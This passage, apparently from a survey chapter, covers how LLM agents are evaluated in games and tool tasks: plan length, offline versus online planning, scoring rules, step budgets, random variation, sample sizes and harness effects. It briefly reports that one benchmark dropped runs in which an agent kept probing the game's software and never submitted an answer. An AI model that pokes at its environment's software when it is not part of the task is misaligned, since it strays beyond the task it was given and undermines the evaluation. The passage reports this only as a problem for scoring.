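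The type of budget also determines which agent succeeds in this example. With a limit of ten actions, the agent that commits to four at a time runs out before it delivers the letter, while the single-action agent just succeeds. With a limit of five calls, the four-action agent succeeds, while the single-action agent runs out at the study door, holding the key. A limit on actions favors frequent checks because extra calls don't count against it, whereas a limit on calls favors long plans, even if they waste some actions.

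### Plan length in EmbodiedBench

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide how many actions to put in each reply. On each call, the model describes the current image, reviews earlier actions and feedback, reasons about the goal, and writes a plan, which it converts into a list of executable actions. If the plan fails or contains an invalid action, the model plans again from the latest state. The benchmark allows several actions per reply partly to save calls, especially when a single small movement barely changes the image.

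Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted planning calls and environment steps separately in *BrainMem*, a paper about adding memory to these agents. On EB-ALFRED, the household chores in EmbodiedBench, GPT-4o averaged 4.4 planning calls and 16.3 steps per episode, or about 3.7 steps per call. The ratio was about 2.5 in navigation and 5 in robot-arm control. GPT-4o may have planned more steps per call than it carried out, because a failed action cuts a plan short.

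All four parts of the benchmark limit environment steps rather than calls to the model: 30 steps for each of the two sets of household tasks, 20 for navigation and 15 for the robot arm. Planning more often therefore doesn't by itself lower an agent's success rate. When Ma and colleagues added their memory system, GPT-4o made slightly more calls on EB-ALFRED (4.8) and took fewer steps (14.3), while its success rate rose from 56.3% to 75.0%. The memory system also provided advice and records of past tasks, so this improvement isn't evidence that shorter plans are better.

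### The 2025 dispute over whole-plan puzzles

In June 2025, researchers argued about tests in which a model had to write out a whole solution without seeing the result of any move. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and checked the solutions with simulators. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 discs, which take 31 moves. Models began to fail at around 8 discs, which take 255, and accuracy collapsed to near zero on larger puzzles. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues saw these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

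Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had counted output limits as failures of reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution some 82,000, but the models were allowed at most 64,000. This objection is sound for the largest puzzles, but an 8-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. The reply suggests that models cut their answers short before they had to, and cites a transcript in which the output states that it is doing so. Stopping early can't explain wrong moves partway through a list, such as Claude's first error with 10 discs, which often came around move 100.

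Another objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the test counted these cases as failures, so those results should be excluded. But Claude had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves.

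Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. This shows that the models knew the method, but in one of Shojaee and colleagues' tests, models failed even when given the method. The models had difficulty carrying out a long procedure without a mistake, which a program does for them.

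Later evidence suggests that this difficulty was not permanent. After the dispute, Sinha and colleagues reported that GPT-5 performed more than 2,000 additions in one reply. Adding numbers isn't the same as moving discs, but this result makes it hard to treat 255 moves as a general limit. The puzzle tests also provide little evidence about how an agent would perform if it saw the pegs after every move and could correct itself.

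### Offline and online planning

Offline planning means producing a complete plan before acting, while online planning alternates planning with acting and observing. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) compares the two on the same 50 tasks, ten of which are impossible. The tasks include stacking blocks, delivering packages, and assigning hospital patients to beds. The model reads each task in ordinary language, while a hidden formal description determines which actions are legal and whether the goal is reachable.

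In the offline test, the model receives the full description and returns either a complete plan or the answer "no plan exists". In the online test, the agent uses tools that either return information, such as the rules or the current state, or change the world. It can make up to 20 tool calls, or three times the number of actions in the shortest solution if that is more. In both tests, a single illegal action means failure.

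The researchers prove that online play weakly dominates offline planning, meaning that the best online agent can always do at least as well. An online agent can copy any offline planner as follows:

1. It makes four information calls, which together return everything in the offline description.
2. It runs the offline planner internally and gets the same plan.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and submits the result.

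For a plan of $n$ actions, this takes $n+5$ calls. The world is deterministic, so an action that is legal in the written plan is also legal when the agent takes it. Every successful offline plan in the study would have fit within the online budget.

The actual agents did worse online. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model completed.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
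|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | | | | |
| Direct request for a plan | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Chain of thought: reason first | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve: list sub-goals first | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Step-Back: list constraints first | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Self-Refine: check names and format, then revise | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts: compare partial plans | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
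| **Online** | | | | |
| ReAct | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflexion: ReAct with notes on malformed calls | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Critic: ReAct with a review of each action | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

The best offline result is 77.5% and the best online result is 40.0%, but the offline figure is the best of six methods and the online figure is the best of three. The two simplest methods, a direct request and ReAct, differ by 5 to 17.5 points, in the same direction for all four models. Differences within each half of the table are less certain. With one run on 40 tasks, none is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and did worse for three of the four models.

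The online agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and illegal actions ended about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks. But offline planners can't check the state at all, so the lack of checks doesn't explain why the online agents did worse. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the online agents committed to actions before working out a complete plan. Another possible cause is that the offline model receives all the rules in its prompt, while the online agent has to ask for them. Putting the full description in the online agent's prompt, and running it with and without a request for a complete plan, would help to separate these causes.

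The test also removes the main advantage of acting step by step. In the locked-door example, trying the handle would have ended the episode. The researchers acknowledge that online agents would benefit if an illegal action only returned an error message. The agent can also obtain all the relevant facts at the start, so there are no hidden locks to discover. The results show that these older models, none trained for long reasoning, often failed to make good use of the chance to act step by step, but the test did not measure whether whole plans are better in a game with surprises.

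The call limit affected the Critic agents in particular. Every proposed action used a call, even if the critic rejected it. On solvable tasks, 15% of their attempts ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct. A limit on actions alone would not have penalised the critic's reviews.

### Whole plans, single steps and second thoughts

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 12 models on planning with software tools. In one part, the model writes a complete plan. In another, it reads a partly completed task, including what earlier tool calls returned, and predicts the next one to three actions. A language model grades both kinds of answer, so the main scores measure how good a plan looks to the grader, not what happens when it is carried out.

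All 12 models scored lower on whole plans than on next steps. GPT-5 was correct on 74.5% of whole plans and 77.4% of next steps, while GPT-4o was correct on 19.5% and 57.6%. A task takes many steps, and the next-step test supplied a sound record of the earlier ones, so these scores don't mean that GPT-4o would complete three times as many tasks by working step by step. With a 57.6% chance of getting each step right, it would get three in a row right 19% of the time, about the same as its score for whole plans. Predicting further ahead was also harder within the step-by-step part, where every model became less accurate as the number of actions rose from one to three.

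Irrelevant tools also hurt the strongest models more when they planned the whole task than when they chose only the next step. When Sun and colleagues added tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's correctness fell by 22 points on whole plans and by 7 on next steps. A model that writes a whole plan has more chances to pick a wrong tool, and it gets no feedback after its first wrong choice.

The group then asked six open-weight models to review and revise their answers. When the models had a list of common planning errors to look for, whole-plan correctness rose by 13 to 29 points. Without the list, the change ranged from −5 to +7 points. Reviewing next-step answers, with or without the list, lowered their correctness in 10 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 17 points.

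Sun and colleagues attribute these losses to over-correction, in which a model abandons a good answer after reviewing it. The starting scores probably contribute, because 60% to 79% of the next-step answers were right before revision, compared with only 9% to 31% of the whole plans, so revision could spoil more of them. Comments from a separate critic did not lower correctness in any comparison, so the harm came from the models' reviews of their own work rather than from revision in general.

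The group also carried out some plans on 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Writing a plan before acting raised the average score in five of six comparisons, usually slightly. Revising the plan after a critique by Gemini 3 Pro raised the score further in all six, though part of that gain came from the help of a second, stronger model.

### Whether agents follow the plans they write

A model can write a good plan and then ignore it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (September 2026) had models choose a planning mode and write a plan. They then put the plan in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. A program checked whether the agent carried out the steps in the declared order, allowing other actions in between.

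On ALFWorld's household chores, the three models followed the plan in only 22% to 27% of episodes. The rate was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps, 5% to 21% for six or seven steps, and almost zero for longer plans. These percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the program's agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35. A longer plan also gives an agent more chances to break the order, and leaving the plan can be the right choice, for example when the plan says to take a mug from the counter but the mug is on a shelf.

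Oota and colleagues also built a separate program for each planning mode, so that the harness controlled how the agent used its plan. The table shows average percentage success rates on 134 ALFWorld games over three seeds.

| Way of planning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a written plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 |
| ReAct with the plan in its prompt | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
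| Predefined: fixed plan, no revision | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Sequential: one step, then revise the rest | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 |
| Hierarchical: sub-goals for separate workers | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Search: try several plans, keep the best attempt | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |
| Model chooses one of the four modes | 72.1 | 66.7 | 56.0 |

Comparing the predefined and sequential modes comes closest to a direct test of replanning. Revising the plan after each step raised success by 8 points for DeepSeek, 11 for Qwen and 4 for Gemma. This fits the locked-door example, since an agent in ALFWorld often has to guess where an object is and may be wrong.

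Putting a plan in the prompt added at most 4 points, while the special programs often added much more. But the programs changed more than how closely the agent followed its plan. In hierarchical mode, for instance, one model call divides up the work and others carry it out. Gemma also rose from 15.3% to 51.5% with a fixed plan, which suggests that the ordinary ReAct loop suited that model badly. Finishing the plan didn't guarantee success either. In sequential mode, DeepSeek completed every plan, as revised along the way, but succeeded in 63% of episodes. In hierarchical mode, it completed its whole plan in only 37% of episodes but succeeded in 84%.

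Search also has the advantage of trying about three plans per game on average, each from a reset environment, after which a language model judges which attempt is most promising. With three attempts and the same judge, DeepSeek's ReAct agent reached 52.6%, far below the 91.8% for search, so retries alone don't explain the result. But a robot that has put a letter in the wrong room can't reset the house, so the hierarchical score of 84.0% is more useful for such settings.

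When the models chose a mode for each task, they did no better than if the same mix of modes had been assigned to tasks at random. On ALFWorld, all three models would have done better if the harness had always used the hierarchical mode.

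## Scoring rules, step budgets and random variation

Oota and colleagues scored each ALFWorld game as a success or a failure. Giving credit for partly finished chores would have changed the scores for the same games, and a different step limit or set of random seeds could have changed them too.

### The same moves under different rules

Suppose a game has five levels, and people need about 20 actions for each. Agent A finishes all five but takes 40 actions per level. Agent B finishes the first four in 20 actions each, then gets stuck on the last level and runs out of steps after another 100 actions.

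| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success: finished the whole game | 1 | 0 |
| Progress: share of levels finished | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reward: one point per level, minus 0.01 per action | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| RHAE, the efficiency score of ARC-AGI-3 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Agent A leads on success, progress and reward, while agent B leads on RHAE. The reward depends on an arbitrary penalty for each action, and the two agents would tie on reward if that penalty were 0.05 points.

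A success rate suits tasks where an unfinished job is worthless, but it can't distinguish between agents that all fail. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player climbs a tower and fights a boss at the end of each act. The models played with and without a store of notes and strategy guides built from another model's games. Neither model won any of its five games in either condition. The paper also used a progress score, which is 100 for a win and otherwise the floor reached plus about 17.3 points per boss beaten. With the store, Qwen 3.6 27B's score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Both changes could be chance, because the 95% intervals for the scores with the store include the scores without it.

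A win rate also depends on the opponent. A high score against the opponent in LLM CHESS that picks its moves at random is a poor guide to how a model would do against a club player.

### How RHAE works

For each level $l$ of a game, let $h_l$ be the number of actions in the human baseline and $a_l$ the number the agent took. *ARC-AGI-3* defines the level score as

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

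with $S_l=0$ for a level the agent didn't finish. If the game has $n$ levels and the agent finished the first $k$, the game score is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+n\cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right).$$

The benchmark score is the average of $E$ over all games.

Take a game with two levels. An agent finishes level 1 in the human number of actions and level 2 in twice that number. The level scores are $1$ and $(1/2)^2=0.25$, so the game score is

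$$\frac{1\times 1+2\times 0.25}{1+2}=0.5.$$

If the score measured only completion, it would be 1. Squaring increases the penalty for inefficiency; without it, level 2 would have scored 0.5. Later levels have more weight because an agent can sometimes pass the first level by luck.

The first term in the formula for $E$ caps the game score according to how many levels the agent finished. An agent that finishes four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it played them.

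The cap on each level prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the game score, but ARC Prize has published two versions of it. The formula in the paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which allows a level score of up to 1.32. The paper's text and ARC Prize's online documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum. If the agent in the example had finished level 1 in half the human number of actions, its game score would be 0.61 by the formula and 0.55 by the text.

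ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a score of 100% as beating every level at least as efficiently as the median human. The scoring rules are slightly looser, because a fast level can make up for a slow one. In the two-level game, an agent that scores 1.15 on level 2 needs only 0.70 on level 1 for a full score, so it could take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on level 1.

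The "median human" is the median among people who finished the level. If four people finished, the baseline is the third fastest. In two of the public games, only two people completed every level, out of 12 who tried one game and 14 who tried the other, so the baseline for the last level of each game is the slower of its two finishers.

Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-fastest person's action count, and each level's score was capped at 1.0. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 60 actions, and an agent takes 50. The agent's level score would have been $(25/50)^2=0.25$ under the old baseline and is $(40/50)^2=0.64$ under the new one. ARC Prize estimated that the changes to the baseline and cap raised scores by only about half a percentage point overall. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games, released the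 same day as the scoring changes, so public-set scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

RHAE counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries. An agent that reasons for an hour before each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in seconds. ARC Prize plots the cost of each run separately.

### When the budget runs out

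A step limit that is too low can make a slow but sound agent look incapable. Suppose a careful agent takes 45 steps to complete each chore, while a hasty one completes 60% of the chores in 20 steps each and never completes the rest. With a limit of 40 steps, the careful agent scores 0% and the hasty one 60%. With a limit of 50, the careful agent scores 100%.

*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) measured this effect by varying how many steps agents could take beyond the shortest solution. With no extra steps, an agent without prior experience never succeeded, while one with examples of earlier tasks in its prompt succeeded 15% of the time. As the allowance grew to six extra steps, success rose for both agents but faster for the one with examples, so the gap between them widened.

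A tight budget can also hide the benefit of training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning under different limits on the number of interactions. In FrozenLake, a grid game about crossing ice without falling into holes, the trained model had an advantage only when the limit was generous. Some tasks are impossible under the smallest limits because even the shortest path is too long, but both models still had plenty of room to improve under tight limits.

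One way to choose a limit is to raise it until the score stops improving. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) set its BabyAI limit of 30 model calls this way. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, tried limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 increased success, and far fewer episodes ended at the limit. Raising it to 15 added almost nothing, so the remaining failures must have had other causes.

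Many step limits are chosen less carefully. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) gives agents 49 steps in ALFWorld and 100 in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, because earlier papers did. What counts as a step also varies. In the same paper, a step in ALFWorld is one command to the game, but in a customer-service test the user's turns count too. The robot agents in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) had several limits at once: 100 model calls and 90 minutes per episode, 8,192 output tokens per call, and a step limit that depended on the task. No episode reached the time limit, which rules out slow servers as a cause of failure.

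A full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. This is true of the level itself, but the agent also cannot play the later ones. Suppose an agent plays a five-level game at human pace except on level 2, where it needs six times the human number of actions to work out the rules. It would score 87% without the limit but 7% with it, because the game would end on level 2.

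Removing the step limit creates a different problem, because agents differ in when they choose to stop. *UltraHorizon* (2025) found that some models submitted their answers too early and others too late, so it tested them both with a fixed number of steps and with the choice of when to stop.

Researchers must also decide how to treat episodes that never finish properly. Cheng and colleagues count only completed games. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves some runs out of its averages because the agent kept probing the game's software and never submitted an answer. Leaving out a run is fair to the model if the server crashed, but it overstates the model's performance if the agent strayed from the task.

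### Why a second run gives a different score

An agent's score depends partly on the environment's seed, which determines the map, the cards or the positions of objects, because some seeds are easier than others. The model also usually picks its words partly at random. Opponents may vary their play, and a provider can change the model it serves under the same name. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) identifies two more sources of variation, the outside services that agents call and the design of the scoring function.

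Scores can vary widely by chance, even when the researchers change nothing. In BabyAI's door missions, one agent scored between 30% and 65% on the same layouts with different sampling seeds. On an ARC-AGI-3 game, two runs of the same configuration differed by 40 points.

Many researchers try to remove a model's randomness by setting its temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the most probable next word. Runs still vary, because the servers' arithmetic depends slightly on how they group requests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Depending on the setting, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. At temperature 0, one agent's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text,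 and this small difference then led to different solutions.

Repeated runs allow two further scores. One model solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% matters if a user can check answers and retry, and the 15.5% if every attempt has to work.

### How many episodes are enough

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 20 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the standard error of its success rate is

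$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{20}}=0.112,$$

and the usual 95% interval is $0.5\pm 1.96\times 0.112$, or 28% to 72%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 30% to 70%. The difference matters most at the extremes. For an agent with no successes in 20 episodes, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's gives 0% to 16%.

To compare two agents with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of episodes each one needs is about

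$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% therefore requires $7.84\times 0.49/0.01$, or about 385 episodes per agent. With 20 episodes per agent, the chance of detecting the same rise is about one in ten.

Few studies of games come close to 385. Cheng and colleagues note that published tests typically use 3 to 25 episodes per condition, and their own main experiment, on Slay the Spire 2, used 10. A game has a median length of about 80 minutes, and the developer says people win 16% of games at the easiest difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 3 of 10 games with a plain harness and 6 of 10 when the harness added strategy guides for the current situation.

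The number of wins doubled from 3 to 6, but the intervals for the two win rates overlap widely, at 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of $p\approx 0.37$ that chance alone would divide the 9 wins between the two groups at least this unevenly. Pooling all the conditions with guides (18 wins in 30) and all those without them (7 in 20) gives $p\approx 0.15$. Cheng and colleagues call the result directional and don't claim an effect. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, they would need about 40 games per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 80 minutes a game, the 60 extra games would take around 80 hours.

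CausalGame scores are based on many measurements but few attempts, and the two are easy to confuse. The agent designs a drone by dividing armour among its parts. It can test up to 200 drones before submitting a final design, and its score is the percentage of drones that survive when the game flies that design 1,000 times. These flights measure the design's survival rate to within about three percentage points, but each model made only three attempts per scenario, and its designs could differ greatly between attempts.

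In the basic scenario, Qwen3.7-Max averaged 66.8% with a standard deviation of 28.6 points. With only three attempts, the 95% interval has to use a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96:

$$66.8\pm\frac{4.30\times 28.6}{\sqrt{3}}=66.8\pm 71.1.$$

This runs from −4% to 138%, so it excludes no possible score.

The averages over all 14 scenarios are much more precise than their printed margins of error suggest. Chen and colleagues print ±12.3 points beside the highest average, 68.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but 12.3 is the mean of the margins for the 14 individual scenarios. The margin for the average itself is smaller because errors in different scenarios partly cancel. If the attempts are independent, the standard deviations in the paper imply a margin of about 2 points. That is small enough to distinguish Claude from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which averaged 49.5%, but not from GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.5 High,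 which both averaged 67.8%.

### Matched seeds

Researchers can get more out of the same number of episodes by running both agents on the same seeds. If agent A gets a map with water nearby and agent B gets a desert, part of the difference in their scores comes from the maps. Giving both agents both maps removes much of this luck. For scores $A$ and $B$ on the same seed,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

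When seeds that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is positive and the comparison is more precise. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting the rise from 50% to 60% would take about 193 seeds instead of 385.

The analysis has to use the pairing too. Suppose A wins on 10 of 20 seeds and B on 16. Fisher's test, which treats the games as unrelated, gives $p\approx 0.10$. A paired test counts only the seeds where the results differ. If B won on every seed that A won and on six more, all six differences favor B, and the paired test gives $p=2\times(1/2)^6\approx 0.03$. If B instead won on eight seeds that A lost, and A won on two that B lost, the totals would be the same but the paired test would give $p\approx 0.11$.

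*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves that comparing agents on the same random seeds reduces variance when their outcomes on each seed are positively correlated, and tests this in an economic simulation. In a long game, the correlation may fade. Two agents can start with the same deck, but if one of them triggers an extra shuffle, they may draw different cards from then on. Game designers can reduce this by using separate random number generators for the map, the cards and the enemies. Matching the environment's seed doesn't remove the model's own randomness, so repeated runs on each seed are still useful.

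### Scoring every decision

Even a precise win rate doesn't show how an agent won. In poker, a player who never looks at their cards will still win some hands. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) therefore scored every decision made by three small open-weight models in five games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and two simple forms of poker. Each model played four opponents. For comparison, they computed a near-equilibrium strategy for each game, one that opponents could barely exploit.

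One of their tests checks whether an agent's action ever depends on the situation. They grouped decisions in which the agent had the same seat and legal actions but saw different prompts, for instance because it held a different card. If the agent chose the same action for every prompt in a group, they counted those decisions as blind to the state.

Of the 60 combinations of model, game and opponent, 14 couldn't be tested because the agent never saw different prompts within a group. In another 8, the reference strategy's most likely action was also constant, so a constant action wasn't evidence of a fault. Among the remaining 38, the model's action never changed with the state in 10, always changed in 8 and sometimes changed in 20.

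In Kuhn poker, where each player holds a single card, a measure of results can fail to show that an agent ignores the state. OLMo-2-13B ignored the state in all of its decisions and Qwen2.5-14B in none, yet OLMo chose an action within 0.01 points of the best available value slightly more often, in 83% of decisions compared with 78% for Qwen. A likely reason is that equilibrium play in poker often mixes actions of equal value, so a player with a fixed habit can lose little against the reference strategy. An opponent who noticed the habit could exploit it.

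Kingston and colleagues also asked each model in a separate call to state its belief about the opponent's hidden information, then checked whether its action was a best response to that belief. Where the action did respond to the state, it agreed with the stated belief more often than chance for Qwen (by 19 percentage points) and Mistral-Nemo (by 17), but not for OLMo. This doesn't prove that OLMo ignored its beliefs. The belief prompt specified an opponent who can't be exploited, while the action prompt described no opponent, so the model may have assumed a different opponent in each call.

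The findings on constant actions depend heavily on the settings. The main runs used temperature 0. At 0.2, the number of combinations with a fully constant action fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50, and the share of OLMo's Kuhn poker decisions that ignored the state fell from 100% to zero. Some of that fall could be noise rather than attention to the cards, since a single stray action breaks a constant pattern. Prompt wording also mattered. With an earlier version, Mistral, rather than OLMo, always ignored the state in Kuhn poker, while OLMo did so in at most 37% of its decisions.

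The method also needs a game small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly, which rules out Slay the Spire 2 and NetHack. Because the reference solution assumes a strong opponent, the method can count a move as a mistake when the move correctly exploits a weak opponent. Researchers could still check whether actions change with the state in larger games, because that check doesn't require a solved game. They could replay a saved position with one important fact changed.

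## Separating the model's contribution from the harness's

If one team gives its model a map, a notebook and a code interpreter, and another team gives a different model none of these, the gap between their scores reflects both the models and the harnesses. Even a gap far too large to be chance can therefore be weak evidence about the models.

### Three comparisons

Researchers can compare models under one harness, harnesses for one model, or complete agents. Each comparison requires them to hold different factors constant.

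| Question | What differs | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under this harness? | The model | Prompts, observations, memory, parsing and retries, as well as the tasks, scoring and budget |
| Which harness is better for this model? | The harness | The model version, the software that runs it and its context window, as well as the tasks, scoring and budget |
| Which complete agent is better? | The model and harness together | The tasks, scoring, safety rules and limits on resources |

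The first and last rows follow *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which likens the difference to motor racing, where a test bench compares engines but a lap time also depends on the car, the driver and the tyres. A better way of summarising old turns is a fair advantage for a complete agent, but it makes a comparison of models unfair if only one of them gets it.

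The paper's third category is robustness, in which researchers keep a model or agent fixed and vary conditions they named in advance. Running one model in several harnesses is an example. The paper doesn't treat the choice of harness as a separate question.

Even a well-matched comparison of models supports conclusions only for the harness it used. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared harness may suit one family of models better than another.

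### Splitting a score into four parts

Researchers can measure how well a harness suits a model by running every model in every harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this with medical tasks instead of games. The agents calculated clinical scores, answered questions about long patient histories, processed clinical data and used hospital web portals. The researchers write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ with seed $s$ as

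$$y_{mhs}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mhs}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all models and harnesses, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s average is above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_h$ is the same for harness $h$. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the difference between model $m$'s average score in harness $h$ and $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$, and $\varepsilon_{mhs}$ is the variation between runs.

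Suppose model A scores 40 in one harness and 60 in another, while model B scores 30 in both. The overall average is 40. Model A's effect is +10 and the second harness's effect is +5, so adding both to the average gives a predicted score of 55 for model A in that harness. Its score is 60, so the interaction is +5. Squaring each effect and summing across the four scores gives 400 for the model, 100 for the harness and 100 for the interaction, so the model accounts for two thirds of the variation.

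This calculation needs repeated runs of each model-harness pair, because one run isn't enough to distinguish an interaction between the two from luck. ARC Prize uses a single run for each published result, so its ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard doesn't provide enough data to separate the two contributions.

Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, with three seeds. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. The shares differed a lot by kind of task. On the patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On the data-processing tasks, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%.

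These percentages also depend on which models and harnesses a study includes. The more the models differ in ability, the less important the harness looks. On the patient histories, the variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models when the study counted all five models, but 1.45 times when it counted only three. A different set of models and harnesses could therefore give a figure very different from 58%.

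No harness was best for every model and task. The best harness had a clear lead over the next in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type, both with Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

Many of the score differences between harnesses came from episodes that ended without an answer. On the calculations and patient histories, answer rates differed by as much as 54 percentage points. On questions that the model answered in every harness, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type. A harness may therefore score low because its agents failed to submit answers, which is often easier to fix than bad reasoning.

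The researchers also built a harness with parts they could switch off one at a time. When they stopped showing GPT-OSS-120B its plan on every turn and removed the tool for updating it, success on the web-portal tasks fell from 18% to about zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at about 44% with or without the plan. Testing only one of these models would have misled readers about how useful the planning tool is.

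### The same models in four harnesses

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes similar comparisons in a game. The agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal while satisfying hidden rules. If a submitted path breaks a rule, the game highlights the cells where it went wrong. The test set has 17 private games with 20 levels each. The main score is RHAE over the first five levels, measured against members of the research team who hadn't seen the rules.

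The standard WITNESS harness shows the board as text with a legend. It also keeps a record of recent attempts and a list of rules that the model has inferred and can edit. The model can send up to 16 actions per reply but can't run code. The table gives average scores for this harness and three others, with standard deviations over five seeds. The two Claude models have only two seeds in Prime-Agent, because Claude's content filter often blocked requests there.

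| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WITNESS harness | 30.58 ± 2.00 | 22.77 ± 4.27 | 24.62 ± 4.02 | 6.42 ± 1.19 |
| Same, with a raw 64-by-64 grid instead of the text board | 30.29 ± 4.92 | 10.95 ± 2.80 | 8.71 ± 2.91 | 1.03 ± 0.30 |
| Minimal harness with the raw grid | 11.33 ± 3.02 | 3.31 ± 1.11 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Prime-Agent, which can run code | 68.11 ± 6.33 | 59.88 ± 0.75 | 47.99 ± 3.96 | 26.60 ± 6.39 |

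Opus 5 has the highest average in every row, but its lead over Kimi K3 grows from 6 points with the text board to 22 without it. Comparing scores from different rows would be misleading. For example, Qwen3.8-27B in Prime-Agent scores higher than Opus 4.8 in the WITNESS harness, although Opus 4.8 is far ahead whenever the two use the same harness.

Ning and colleagues point out that Kimi K3 is ahead of Opus 4.8 with the text board and behind it with the raw grid. This reversal could easily be chance. For two averages over five seeds with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of the difference is

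$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{5}}.$$

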